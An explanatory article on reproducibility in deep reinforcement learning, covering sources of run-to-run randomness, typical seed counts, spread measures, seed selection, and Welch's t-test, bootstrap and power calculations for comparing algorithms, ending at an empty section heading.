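# Reproducibility and reporting standards in deep reinforcement learning: random seeds, hyperparameter disclosure and score normalisation

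## How a deep reinforcement learning result is produced

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a large adjustable function, to turn what the program observes into what it does next. It became prominent in the 2010s, when such networks learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and to control simulated robots. Researchers compare algorithms by training them on standard tasks and publishing the scores, which are often hard to reproduce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) noted that published results for the same algorithms varied widely, and traced the variation to causes ranging from the random numbers used in training to undocumented details of the code.

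### Agents, environments and returns

The *agent* is the program that learns, and the *environment* is what it acts on, such as a game or a simulated robot. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment produces a reward and the next observation. In an Atari game the observation is the screen, the action is a joystick movement, and the reward is usually the change in the player's score since the last frame. An *episode* is one play-through, from reset to game over. Most set-ups also stop an episode after a fixed time, because some games could otherwise go on for ever. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Tennis, which an agent can prolong indefinitely by never serving.

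The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, which on Atari is the final score. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return.

Most algorithms train on a slightly different quantity from the return that papers report. They maximise a discounted return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a common value, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. On Atari, researchers also usually clip every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so eating a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man counts the same as eating a ghost. The published score is the sum of points, undiscounted and unclipped.

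### The standard tasks and algorithms

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, so that one program can play many games through the same interface. Researchers typically train agents on 50 to 60 of them. Atari 100k, a variant that needs less compute, uses 26 games and limits the agent to 100,000 steps on each, or two to three hours of play.

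Researchers usually simulate robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) assembled 31 control tasks, many of them in MuJoCo. Later papers constantly use several of these, including Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer, where a jointed body has to move forward as fast as it can. The actions are continuous quantities such as joint forces. The DeepMind Control Suite is a separate set of MuJoCo tasks, each with a maximum return of 1,000. Procgen consists of 16 games that generate their levels by program, and researchers use it to test whether an agent can handle levels it has never seen.

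Offline reinforcement learning needs a different kind of benchmark because the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts in the environment during training. D4RL, released in 2020, is the usual collection of such datasets, many of them recorded from robots simulated in MuJoCo. Minari is a newer library that hosts offline datasets in a common format, including versions of D4RL's.

Six algorithms come up often. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the value of each action, which is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it takes a small share of random actions to explore. DQN stores its last million transitions, trains on random samples from them, and computes its learning targets with an older, frozen copy of the network. Rainbow combines DQN with six published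 extensions.

Finding the highest-valued action is easy with 18 joystick moves but difficult with continuous forces, so the robot tasks use different algorithms. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update may move it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) replaces that hard limit with a penalty or a clipping rule. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns action values much as DQN does and trains a second network to output a high-valued action. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns action values from stored experience, but it trains a stochastic policy and adds a reward bonus for randomness.

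### From settings to a table entry

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil et al., 2017) reports that its agent reached 223% of human performance on Atari, against 79% for DQN. Producing the 223% figure took considerable work and a fair number of choices.

Producing a deep reinforcement learning result begins with choosing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. Rainbow lists its hyperparameters in three tables with 28 rows in total, from the learning rate to the size of the shrunken game screen. Trying every combination was infeasible, so the team started from values in earlier papers and adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand, one at a time. They chose the learning rate from three candidates, and the number of successive rewards in each learning target from 1, 3 and 5. They then used the same configuration for all 57 games.

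The next step is training. A run is one complete training from scratch. Each Rainbow run covered 200 million frames of a single game, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. It took roughly ten days on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train most neural networks.

After every million steps, the team paused learning and tested the current agent for 500,000 frames. When training ended, they retested the best-scoring snapshot in two ways. In the first test, each episode opened with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, and the agent scored the 223%. In the second, episodes started from points taken from human games, and the score was 153% with the same training method and the same games.

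A careful experimenter would now repeat everything with new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generators, since runs with identical settings can end far apart. The Rainbow scores from Hessel and colleagues come from a single run per game, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). By contrast, Henderson and colleagues used five seeds to get their score of 2790 ± 62 for PPO on Hopper. They trained PPO for two million steps with each seed, took the average return over the last 100 episodes of each run, and averaged the five results. The 62 is a standard error, the spread between runs divided by the square root of their number, so the runs themselves typically lay about 140 points from their mean.

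Hessel and colleagues then rescaled the raw score on each Atari game so that a random player scores 0% and a human tester 100%, and took the median of the 57 normalised scores. The 223% is therefore Rainbow's score on whichever game ranked 29th. In the same column, the scores for four of the six competing algorithms, including DQN, come from earlier papers, and the other two come from the team's own implementations.

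### Three kinds of reproducibility

Reproducing the 223% could mean several things. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* reports that scientists use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways, sometimes as synonyms. In 2016, Steven Goodman, Daniele Fanelli and John Ioannidis proposed a clearer scheme for science in general. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (Afzaal, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper on medical images, summarises their scheme.

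*Methods reproducibility* means following the same procedure again. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* requires exactly the same results from the same data and tools. For Rainbow, this would take the original code, all 28 settings, the seed, and probably the same hardware and software versions. It is achievable in favourable conditions. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a robot-training toolkit, reports that five PPO runs with the same seed gave learning curves that coincide, whereas runs with five different seeds gave curves that spread widely.

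*Results reproducibility* means getting the same results in a new study that closely matches the old one. Here the new team trains Rainbow with its own seeds, perhaps from its own code, and checks whether the median is near 223%. Agarwal and colleagues say their own work concerns this kind of reproducibility, and that fixing the seed does not help achieve it, because a fixed seed gives no information about how the algorithm would perform with others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, similarly calls for traceable experiments, measured variance and conclusions that do not depend on one hidden seed, but does not require runs to match bit for bit.

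*Inferential reproducibility* means drawing the same conclusions from independent work, which may use quite different tasks. For example, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, tested whether Hessel and colleagues would have reached the same conclusions on much smaller problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and miniature versions of five Atari games. The main conclusion held, since combining all the extensions again gave the better agent overall. A more specific conclusion, about distributional learning, did not hold. This extension predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of their average. Adding it to DQN alone sometimes hurt performance, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped.

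A team can rerun released code and match a curve exactly even though the claim behind it fails on fresh seeds. A claim can also hold up when nobody can regenerate the original figures. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* therefore objects to treating recomputation as the whole of reproducibility, which is common in computer science. Most disputes in deep reinforcement learning concern results and inferences, for which the number of runs matters a great deal.

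### How five runs or fewer became normal

Before neural networks took over, it was practical to run more trials. Bellemare and colleagues averaged each Atari result over 30 trials, each with 5,000 training episodes and then 500 test episodes, using simple linear models on hand-designed features. Agarwal and colleagues compared influential papers by year and found that using five or fewer runs became common with DQN. The supplement to Henderson and colleagues lists the run counts in several well-known deep reinforcement learning papers, and the table below compares some of them with the Atari figures. A3C is an algorithm that learns from many copies of the environment in parallel, and ACKTR is a relative of TRPO.

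| Year | Experiment | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Linear agents on Atari | 30 |
| 2015 | TRPO | 5 |
| 2015 | DDPG | 5 |
| 2016 | A3C | best 5 |
| 2016 | Duan and colleagues, control tasks | 5 |
| 2017 | PPO | 3 to 9 |
| 2017 | ACKTR | best 2 or best 3 |
| 2017 | Rainbow | 1 |

"Best 5" means that the researchers trained more than five agents and averaged only the top five, which is worse than running five and reporting them all. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, described every paper in Henderson's review as using five seeds or fewer. This is a slight overstatement, since PPO's upper figure was nine, but it describes the general practice.

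Computing cost explains much of this. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimated that training Rainbow on all 57 Atari games, with five runs per game at about five days each on an Nvidia P100, takes 1,425 GPU-days (34,200 hours), without any tuning. Agarwal and colleagues cite this estimate when they say that five runs on 50-odd games take more than 1,000 GPU-days. One P100 cost around $6,000 at the time, about twenty months of the average minimum wage in South America. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Rainbow had only one run per game, but at the ten days per run that Hessel and colleagues reported on their own hardware, even that took some 570 GPU-days.

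Some researchers openly acknowledged the trade-off between the number of games and the number of seeds. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, needed about one GPU-year to train an algorithm once on each of 61 games. They ran one seed for the full benchmark and five seeds on a subset of 14 games. Smaller tasks allow more runs. Obando-Ceron and Castro averaged results across 100 runs on their four simplest problems, each of which took under two hours to train on an ordinary processor.

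Computing time cannot fully explain the low run counts, though, because they stayed low even where training was fast. On Atari 100k, which allows only a few hours of play per game, most of the papers that Agarwal and colleagues surveyed used three or five runs, and only a few used 10 or 20. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) cut a run to about 7.5 hours on one consumer GPU and still reported results from only three seeds on each of 53 games, which took roughly 50 GPU-days in all.

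Convention seems to partly explain how many runs researchers use. Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend any particular number of runs but used five themselves. Three years later, Obando-Ceron and Castro cited them for the statement that "at least five" is common. Incentives probably matter too. Agarwal and colleagues remark that more rigour generally leads to more tempered claims, which gives researchers little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

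Opinion has since moved against using only five runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, argues that five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and that even 30 can be too few when a few runs score very differently from the rest. Some studies now use more than five. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses ten seeds for its main results, a number chosen after training 20 seeds on each of eight tasks to see how the uncertainty shrank with more seeds.

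## Random seeds and variation between identical runs

Two training runs with the same algorithm, code and hyperparameters but different random seeds can produce one agent that learns the task and another that never does. The score from a single run therefore depends on chance as well as on the quality of the algorithm.

### Where randomness enters

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed five sources of randomness that most deep reinforcement learning programs share:

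- The network's weights start at random values.
- The agent explores by taking some actions at random.
- The environment itself can be random. Newer versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, for example, can repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever it has just chosen.
- The agent learns from random samples of its stored experience.
- A GPU adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between executions. Because the chip rounds as it goes, the total can differ in its last digits.

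Training an image classifier involves most of these sources of variation too, but the classifier learns from the same pictures regardless. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. Suppose two copies of an agent differ only by a rounding error. They behave identically for thousands of steps, until two actions have almost equal estimated values and the error makes one copy move left and the other right. From then on they encounter different screens and train on different experience, which pushes their weights further apart and makes the next disagreement more likely. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

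They measured it by building a version of DQN that controlled every source of randomness, then letting one source vary at a time. Each group had five agents, trained for 20 million steps on the Atari game Breakout and tested on 100 episodes. The spread below is the standard deviation of the five final scores, as a percentage of their mean.

| Source left uncontrolled | Mean final score | Spread |
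|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0% |
| Sampling of past data | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

The GPU row is the most surprising, since those five agents differed only in rounding. They had the same experience for tens of thousands of steps before the rounding changed an action. The environment row has a low mean because random repeats make the game harder. With five agents per group, the order of the rows is not reliable. Final scores varied more with different initial weights than with GPU rounding, at the 10% significance level, but Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference in variance between initial weights and exploration.

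Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether some initial weights are good and others bad. They used five simulated-robot tasks with especially variable results, where the agent learns from images. They started pairs of runs with the same initial weights and the same early experience, and let all other randomness differ. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. This is compatible with the finding that different initial weights are enough to drive runs apart, because other sources of randomness can do so too.

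Bjorck and colleagues also looked for the cause of the spread, using 40 seeds per task. On the Walker task, much of it came from a few runs that made no progress in the first 500 episodes and mostly never recovered, while the other runs finished fairly close together. In the failed runs, the network's raw outputs had grown so large that every action was at its maximum or minimum value. The gradient, which is used to update the network, is close to zero there, so learning stalled. Rescaling the features in the network's last hidden layer to a fixed length largely prevented this. Together with other fixes, it cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third, while average returns rose.

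If self-generated data causes much of the variation, agents that learn from a fixed dataset should vary less. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) is consistent with this. It tests four offline algorithms on maze navigation and object manipulation, and describes the variance between seeds as small, with averages of 0.0025 to 0.0043 per environment. That is still a standard deviation of five to seven percentage points in success rate, enough to reverse the order of two algorithms a few points apart.

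### What a fixed seed controls

A computer's random number generator follows a fixed procedure, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. To make DQN fully repeatable, Nagarajan and colleagues used separate generators for exploration, data sampling and the random starts of episodes, fixed the initial weights, and switched the GPU to deterministic arithmetic. They then checked at intervals that separate runs had identical weights.

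*GzDRL* compares same-seed and different-seed PPO runs on a task in which a simulated quadrotor must hover. Each run lasted 500,000 steps. The five same-seed runs all finished with a return of 18.43, and their networks matched exactly at every checkpoint. The five different-seed runs finished with a mean return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27.

The ± 0.00 is evidence that the software is deterministic, not that PPO reliably learns to hover. Even the ± 1.27 may understate the variation, because all ten runs used the same hardware and environment seed.

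Fixing the seed also fails to make runs identical if the simulator's timing is uncontrolled. Robotics researchers often run the agent and the simulator as separate processes that exchange messages with varying delays. In the GzDRL experiments, 100 replays of the same task through ROS 2, a common messaging system for robots, produced diverging trajectories. The GzDRL toolkit avoids the problem by advancing the simulator and the agent in lockstep within one process.

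The same seed can give different results on different machines. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between CPU and GPU, even with identical seeds. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic DQN on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Repeated runs on each machine produced identical learning curves, but the curves differed between the machines.

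Determinism is still useful because a researcher who can repeat a run exactly can find a bug in it or work out why a surprising result appeared only once.

### One algorithm that looked like two

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, showed how much luck alone can distort a comparison. They trained TRPO ten times on Half-Cheetah with their best hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, a gap that large would arise by chance less than twice in a thousand comparisons. Henderson and colleagues, a partly overlapping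 team, published the same figures that year.

The experiment shows that groups of runs of the same algorithm can appear to differ, but not how often this happens. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and both papers show one of these splits for Half-Cheetah. If a t-test works as intended, about six of the 126 should give p < 0.05. Comparing the five best runs with the five worst will almost always suggest a real difference, even though every run used the same algorithm.

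The t value of 9 is also oddly large. Ten draws from a single bell curve, sorted into a top five and a bottom five, typically give a t of about 4. The higher value suggests either that the ten runs fell into two clumps or that the tests counted something other than five independent results per group. Islam and colleagues describe the t and p values as averages of t-tests across all of training, which makes them hard to interpret. The same comparison on Hopper gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18, so the well-known result is the stronger of the two.

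The conclusion that five runs can mislead does not depend on that p-value, and much larger experiments now support it.

### The spread across a hundred runs

For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated-control tasks, for a total of 11,800 runs. They scored each run by its average return over all training episodes, so a run that learns late scores lower than one that reaches the same final return earlier.

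Some of the resulting score distributions looked like a bell curve, some had a long tail on one side, and some had two peaks. Only about 32% were compatible with a normal distribution, according to a standard test. On pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores around zero.

Distributions like these make the usual "plus or minus" figures misleading. In a simplified version of the pendulum result, 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so "mean ± standard deviation" covers 193 to 927. That range leaves out all 30 failures and extends well above the highest score.

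The standard error is worse for this purpose. With 100 runs it is about 37, which gives 560 ± 37, and no run scored anywhere near that range. The standard error measures uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks towards zero as runs are added, even though the runs vary as much as before and 30% of 10,000 runs would still fail. Confidence intervals, which the next section covers, have the same limitation. These figures are suitable for judging how precisely an experiment has estimated an average, but someone about to train one agent and put it on a robot needs to know how a single run is likely to turn out.

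Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between a nearly worst run and a nearly best one. They take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, subtract one from the other, and divide by the range of scores possible on the task:

range = (U₉₅ − U₅) / (M − m) × 100%

Here U₉₅ and U₅ are the two percentiles, and M and m are the task's maximum and minimum scores. On the DeepMind Control Suite, M is 1,000 and m is 0, so a range of 30% is a gap of 300 points between the two percentiles. For the MuJoCo tasks, where the limits are hard to derive, M and m are the highest and lowest returns in the paper's own experiments.

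They then compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two algorithms that learn a model of the task and use it to plan a few steps ahead. They again ran each algorithm 100 times on each task. The table shows the average range, first for scores over all of training and then for scores over the last 100,000 steps.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Range, whole training | Range, last 100,000 steps |
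|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% |

TD-MPC has the smallest spread by this measure, but PPO trained for twenty times as many steps as TD-MPC, and each algorithm used one set of default or published hyperparameters. The averages also cover only 21 of the 48 Control Suite tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood dropped the other 27 because at least one algorithm had a 95th-percentile score below 200 on them, and a small spread is desirable only when scores are high, since runs that all fail also have similar scores. TD-MPC itself had a 95th-percentile score below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks.

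For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained image classifiers 100 times each, and the range never exceeded 5%. They suggest 5% as a reasonable target, but none of the four algorithms meets it on average. On five Atari games, the range over all of training averaged 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for Rainbow. The difference between those two algorithms is still clear, because Rainbow's nearly worst runs generally beat DQN's nearly best ones. Small improvements, which are much more common in the literature, don't show such a clear separation between runs.

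Tanaka and Mahmood also retested the rescaling trick from Bjorck and colleagues. It narrowed the spread for PPO, especially when combined with another form of normalisation, but for SAC the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. The more general claim by Bjorck and colleagues, that high variance is not inherent to reinforcement learning, therefore remains plausible but unproven for the standard methods.

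Researchers usually plot learning curves by averaging the runs at each time step and shading a band around the average. If some runs succeed and others fail, the average curve rises to a middling level that matches none of them. Tanaka and Mahmood instead draw every run faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

Both tools need many runs. With 100 runs, five fall below the 5th percentile, but with only five runs, the worst run has to stand in for the 5th percentile. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge this limitation and say that the choice of the middle 90% has no theoretical basis. They still prefer their range to a standard deviation at five runs because it at least reflects the observed scores.

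An agent's success rate during training does not necessarily show how well it will do at evaluation. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes agents that learn to reach goals on an 8×8 grid, with identical settings apart from the seed. Their success at evaluation ranged from about 26% to 67%. One agent succeeded in 46% of episodes in training and 53% at evaluation, while another succeeded in 39% in training and 67% at evaluation.

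### Choosing favourable seeds

When scores vary this much by chance, a researcher can improve a result by choosing which runs to report. Islam and colleagues noted that several known codebases, including the one they were using, contained functions for finding the best random seed. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a paper on privacy-preserving training, uses the term "seed hacking" for picking a few seeds that happen to favour a new method over its baseline.

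If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. In the quadrotor test, with a mean of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, the best of five runs would score about 19.6, an 8% improvement with no change to the algorithm. Reporting the average of the best five runs out of ten adds about 0.74 standard deviations. The gain is much larger if many runs fail outright. Dropping the failures in the simplified pendulum example raises the mean from 560 to 800. An unlucky set of seeds for the baseline also makes a new method look better.

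According to *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, researchers most commonly train several models with different seeds and select the one with the highest mean score. That model is likely to be an outlier, so its score overstates what the algorithm usually achieves, even if the researchers report it honestly.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), a paper on language processing, treats the seed as a hyperparameter that "can and should be optimized just as other hyperparameters are". A team trains several models with different seeds, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and reports its score on separate test data. This is a sensible way to get one good model, and the test score is a fair estimate of that model's performance, but not of what somebody else will get by running the algorithm once.

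Researchers in reinforcement learning often train, select and test an agent on the same game. If they report the same score they used to select a run, luck inflates the published result. Retesting the chosen agent on new episodes removes part of that bias. The seed is not worth sharing, because the cascading effect means it will probably produce a different agent on another GPU. Results from selected runs can still be informative if the paper states how many runs there were and how they were selected.

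### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two runs with the same score can still behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a simulated cheetah run and compared three of them from the same starting position. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. All three performed well.

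Hussing and colleagues tried to make runs more alike by adjusting the bonus for randomness in SAC-style algorithms. Their method trains two networks to estimate action values and increases the bonus in situations where their estimates differ. The difference within one run stands in for differences between runs, and a more random policy is less sensitive to them. On 18 tasks with ten seeds each, this reduced the measured difference between policies about a hundredfold. The strongest setting lowered performance by about 5% for one base algorithm and more than 10% for SAC. The spread in returns fell by up to half for the first algorithm but did not fall for SAC, where some runs still failed to learn.

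Differences of this kind have more serious consequences in language models, which developers now commonly train with reinforcement learning after initial training on text. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model admits that its attempt at a problem has failed. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on examples that included admissions of failure. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning in 20 separate runs, using a reward that depended only on solving the puzzle.

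The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. They admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures, and the standard deviation of this share was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The average share admitted fell slightly, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after it, with ten models above the starting point and ten below. A team that trained only one model could have concluded that reinforcement learning makes models admit more of their failures, or fewer, depending on the seed.

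Feng and colleagues found large variation even with a fixed seed. They changed only how the computer divided each batch of data into smaller pieces, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such divisions, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Five repeats of the same division matched bit for bit. They also saved a model halfway through training and continued it ten times with different random sampling. In the test with the widest spread, out of eight, the continuations ended between 11% and 88%, though the median standard deviation across the tests was ten percentage points.

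Their explanation is that training leaves some behaviour unconstrained because the reward does not depend on it. They tested this with a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question." When the training examples gave no rule for using the phrase, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When the examples tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This supports the explanation reasonably well, though learning to use a phrase according to an explicit rule is also easier than learning when to admit a mistake.

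Penalizing drift from the starting model on failed attempts reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089, but also reduced the number of puzzles solved. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the same penalty reduced the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09, and the solve rate rose slightly. Smaller tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show a large spread in admission rates. In a 32-billion-parameter model, admission rates again varied widely across eight runs, but so did the solve rate, from 30% to 62%.

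*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a result whose sign changed with the seed. It compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, measuring how strongly the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. Across three seeds, the accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, while the accuracy runs span 0.18. Each of the six results, including the negative one, was statistically significant compared with that run's own controls.

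## Comparing two algorithms from a few runs

In the simplest comparison, a researcher trains two algorithms N times each on one task, and the new one has the higher average score. Since runs of a single algorithm can differ widely, the gap may be due to chance, and the researcher needs a rule for deciding when it is too large to attribute to chance.

Any such rule can produce a *false positive*, where it indicates a difference between algorithms that perform equally well on average, or a *false negative*, where it fails to detect a real difference. The *power* of an experiment is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. By convention, researchers accept a false positive rate of 5% and aim for a power of 80%. With N fixed, a stricter rule produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. More runs, or less variable ones, reduce both.

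### Welch's t-test

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two algorithms have the same mean score. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When p falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, researchers call the difference significant.

Welch's t-test divides the gap between the two averages by the uncertainty in that gap:

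t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average scores, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations across runs, and N₁ and N₂ the numbers of runs. The ordinary t-test assumes that both algorithms' scores have the same variance. Welch's version drops that assumption, which suits reinforcement learning because one algorithm's scores often vary much more than another's.

If the null hypothesis is true and the scores are roughly normal, t follows a known bell-shaped distribution. Its width depends on a quantity called the degrees of freedom:

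ν ≈ (s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)² / [(s₁²/N₁)²/(N₁ − 1) + (s₂²/N₂)²/(N₂ − 1)]

With fewer runs, the t-distribution has fewer degrees of freedom (ν) and is wider, so t must be further from zero to count as significant. With five runs per algorithm and equal spreads, ν is 8 and t must be above 2.31 or below −2.31. With hundreds of runs, the threshold falls to about 1.96.

### The bootstrap interval

The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. For five runs of each algorithm, it works like this:

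1. Draw five scores at random from the new algorithm's five, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some scores appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the baseline.
2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% confidence interval for the true difference.

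If the bootstrap interval for the difference in scores excludes zero, the researcher concludes that the algorithms differ. The bootstrap does not require normal scores, but it treats the five observed runs as if they were the only scores the algorithm could produce, and it lacks the t-test's allowance for small samples. With five runs per algorithm, the bootstrap interval is typically about a quarter narrower than the Welch interval, even when the scores are normal.

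### One false positive and one missed difference

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two copies of the same DDPG code, with the same settings, on Half-Cheetah. They trained the copies, labelled "Algo1" and "Algo2", five times each and scored every run by its average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes. Algo1 scored higher. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, so both methods falsely detected a difference between the algorithms.

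Their second example compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding random noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights.

| | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, noise on actions | 3,523 | 3,690 |
| Mean, noise on weights | 4,905 | 5,323 |
| Standard deviations | 1,341 and 990 | 1,086 and 1,454 |
| Welch's test | p = 0.1 | p = 0.0037 |
| Bootstrap interval for the difference | 795 to 2,692 | 732 to 2,612 |

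Welch's test did not detect the difference with five runs but did with ten. The p-value of 0.0037 looks slightly too small, because the means and standard deviations in the table give t = 2.85 and a two-sided p of about 0.011, though the conclusion is the same.

The bootstrap interval excluded zero here with only five runs, but it also excluded zero in the first example, where the two algorithms were identical. A method that has too high a false positive rate will also detect real differences with fewer runs, so this result doesn't show that the bootstrap is better.

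### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. For a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the usual approximation is:

N ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / ε²

N is the number of runs per algorithm and ε is the true difference in means. The constants are the points on a normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For the ten-run figures in the table, with ε = 1,633, the formula gives 7.6, which rounds up to eight runs of each algorithm. Detecting half that difference, which would still be a 22% improvement over the baseline, takes about 31 runs each, because N is proportional to 1/ε². A two-sided test needs about 10 runs of each algorithm to detect the full difference and 39 to detect half of it.

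Before running the larger experiment, Colas and his co-authors did a similar calculation from their five-run results, using the t-distribution instead of the normal curve. They found a 51% chance of missing a difference of 1,382 with five runs and a 19% chance with ten.

The calculation depends on estimates of the standard deviations, and a few pilot runs estimate them poorly. *How Many Random Seeds?* gives the example of a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations, which takes 17 runs per algorithm to detect. If five pilot runs underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, which is well within the normal error for that many runs, the formula gives seven. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most published comparisons use in total.

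Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With the five-run standard deviations above, a difference would be significant under Welch's test only if it exceeded about 1,750 points, which is more than the ten-run estimate of 1,633. A lab that ran this experiment with five seeds and published only if the result was significant would almost certainly overstate the improvement.

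Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated the power of several statistical tests. They expressed the difference between two algorithms as a relative effect size, the gap in means divided by the typical standard deviation between runs. The table shows how often Welch's test detected a real difference between two normal distributions with equal spread.

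| Runs per algorithm | Effect size 0.5 | Effect size 1 | Effect size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

The DDPG difference above has an effect size of about 1.3. Colas and colleagues also trained SAC and TD3 (an improved version of DDPG) 192 times each on Half-Cheetah. SAC was ahead by 0.93 standard deviations, and detecting that difference reliably took 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm.

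Researchers often compare algorithms using only a few runs. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the deep reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 18 that used MuJoCo tasks, 11 had between three and five runs and only three had more than ten. Five runs can be enough to detect a very large improvement, but they will usually miss an improvement of one standard deviation.

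### Measured error rates with few runs

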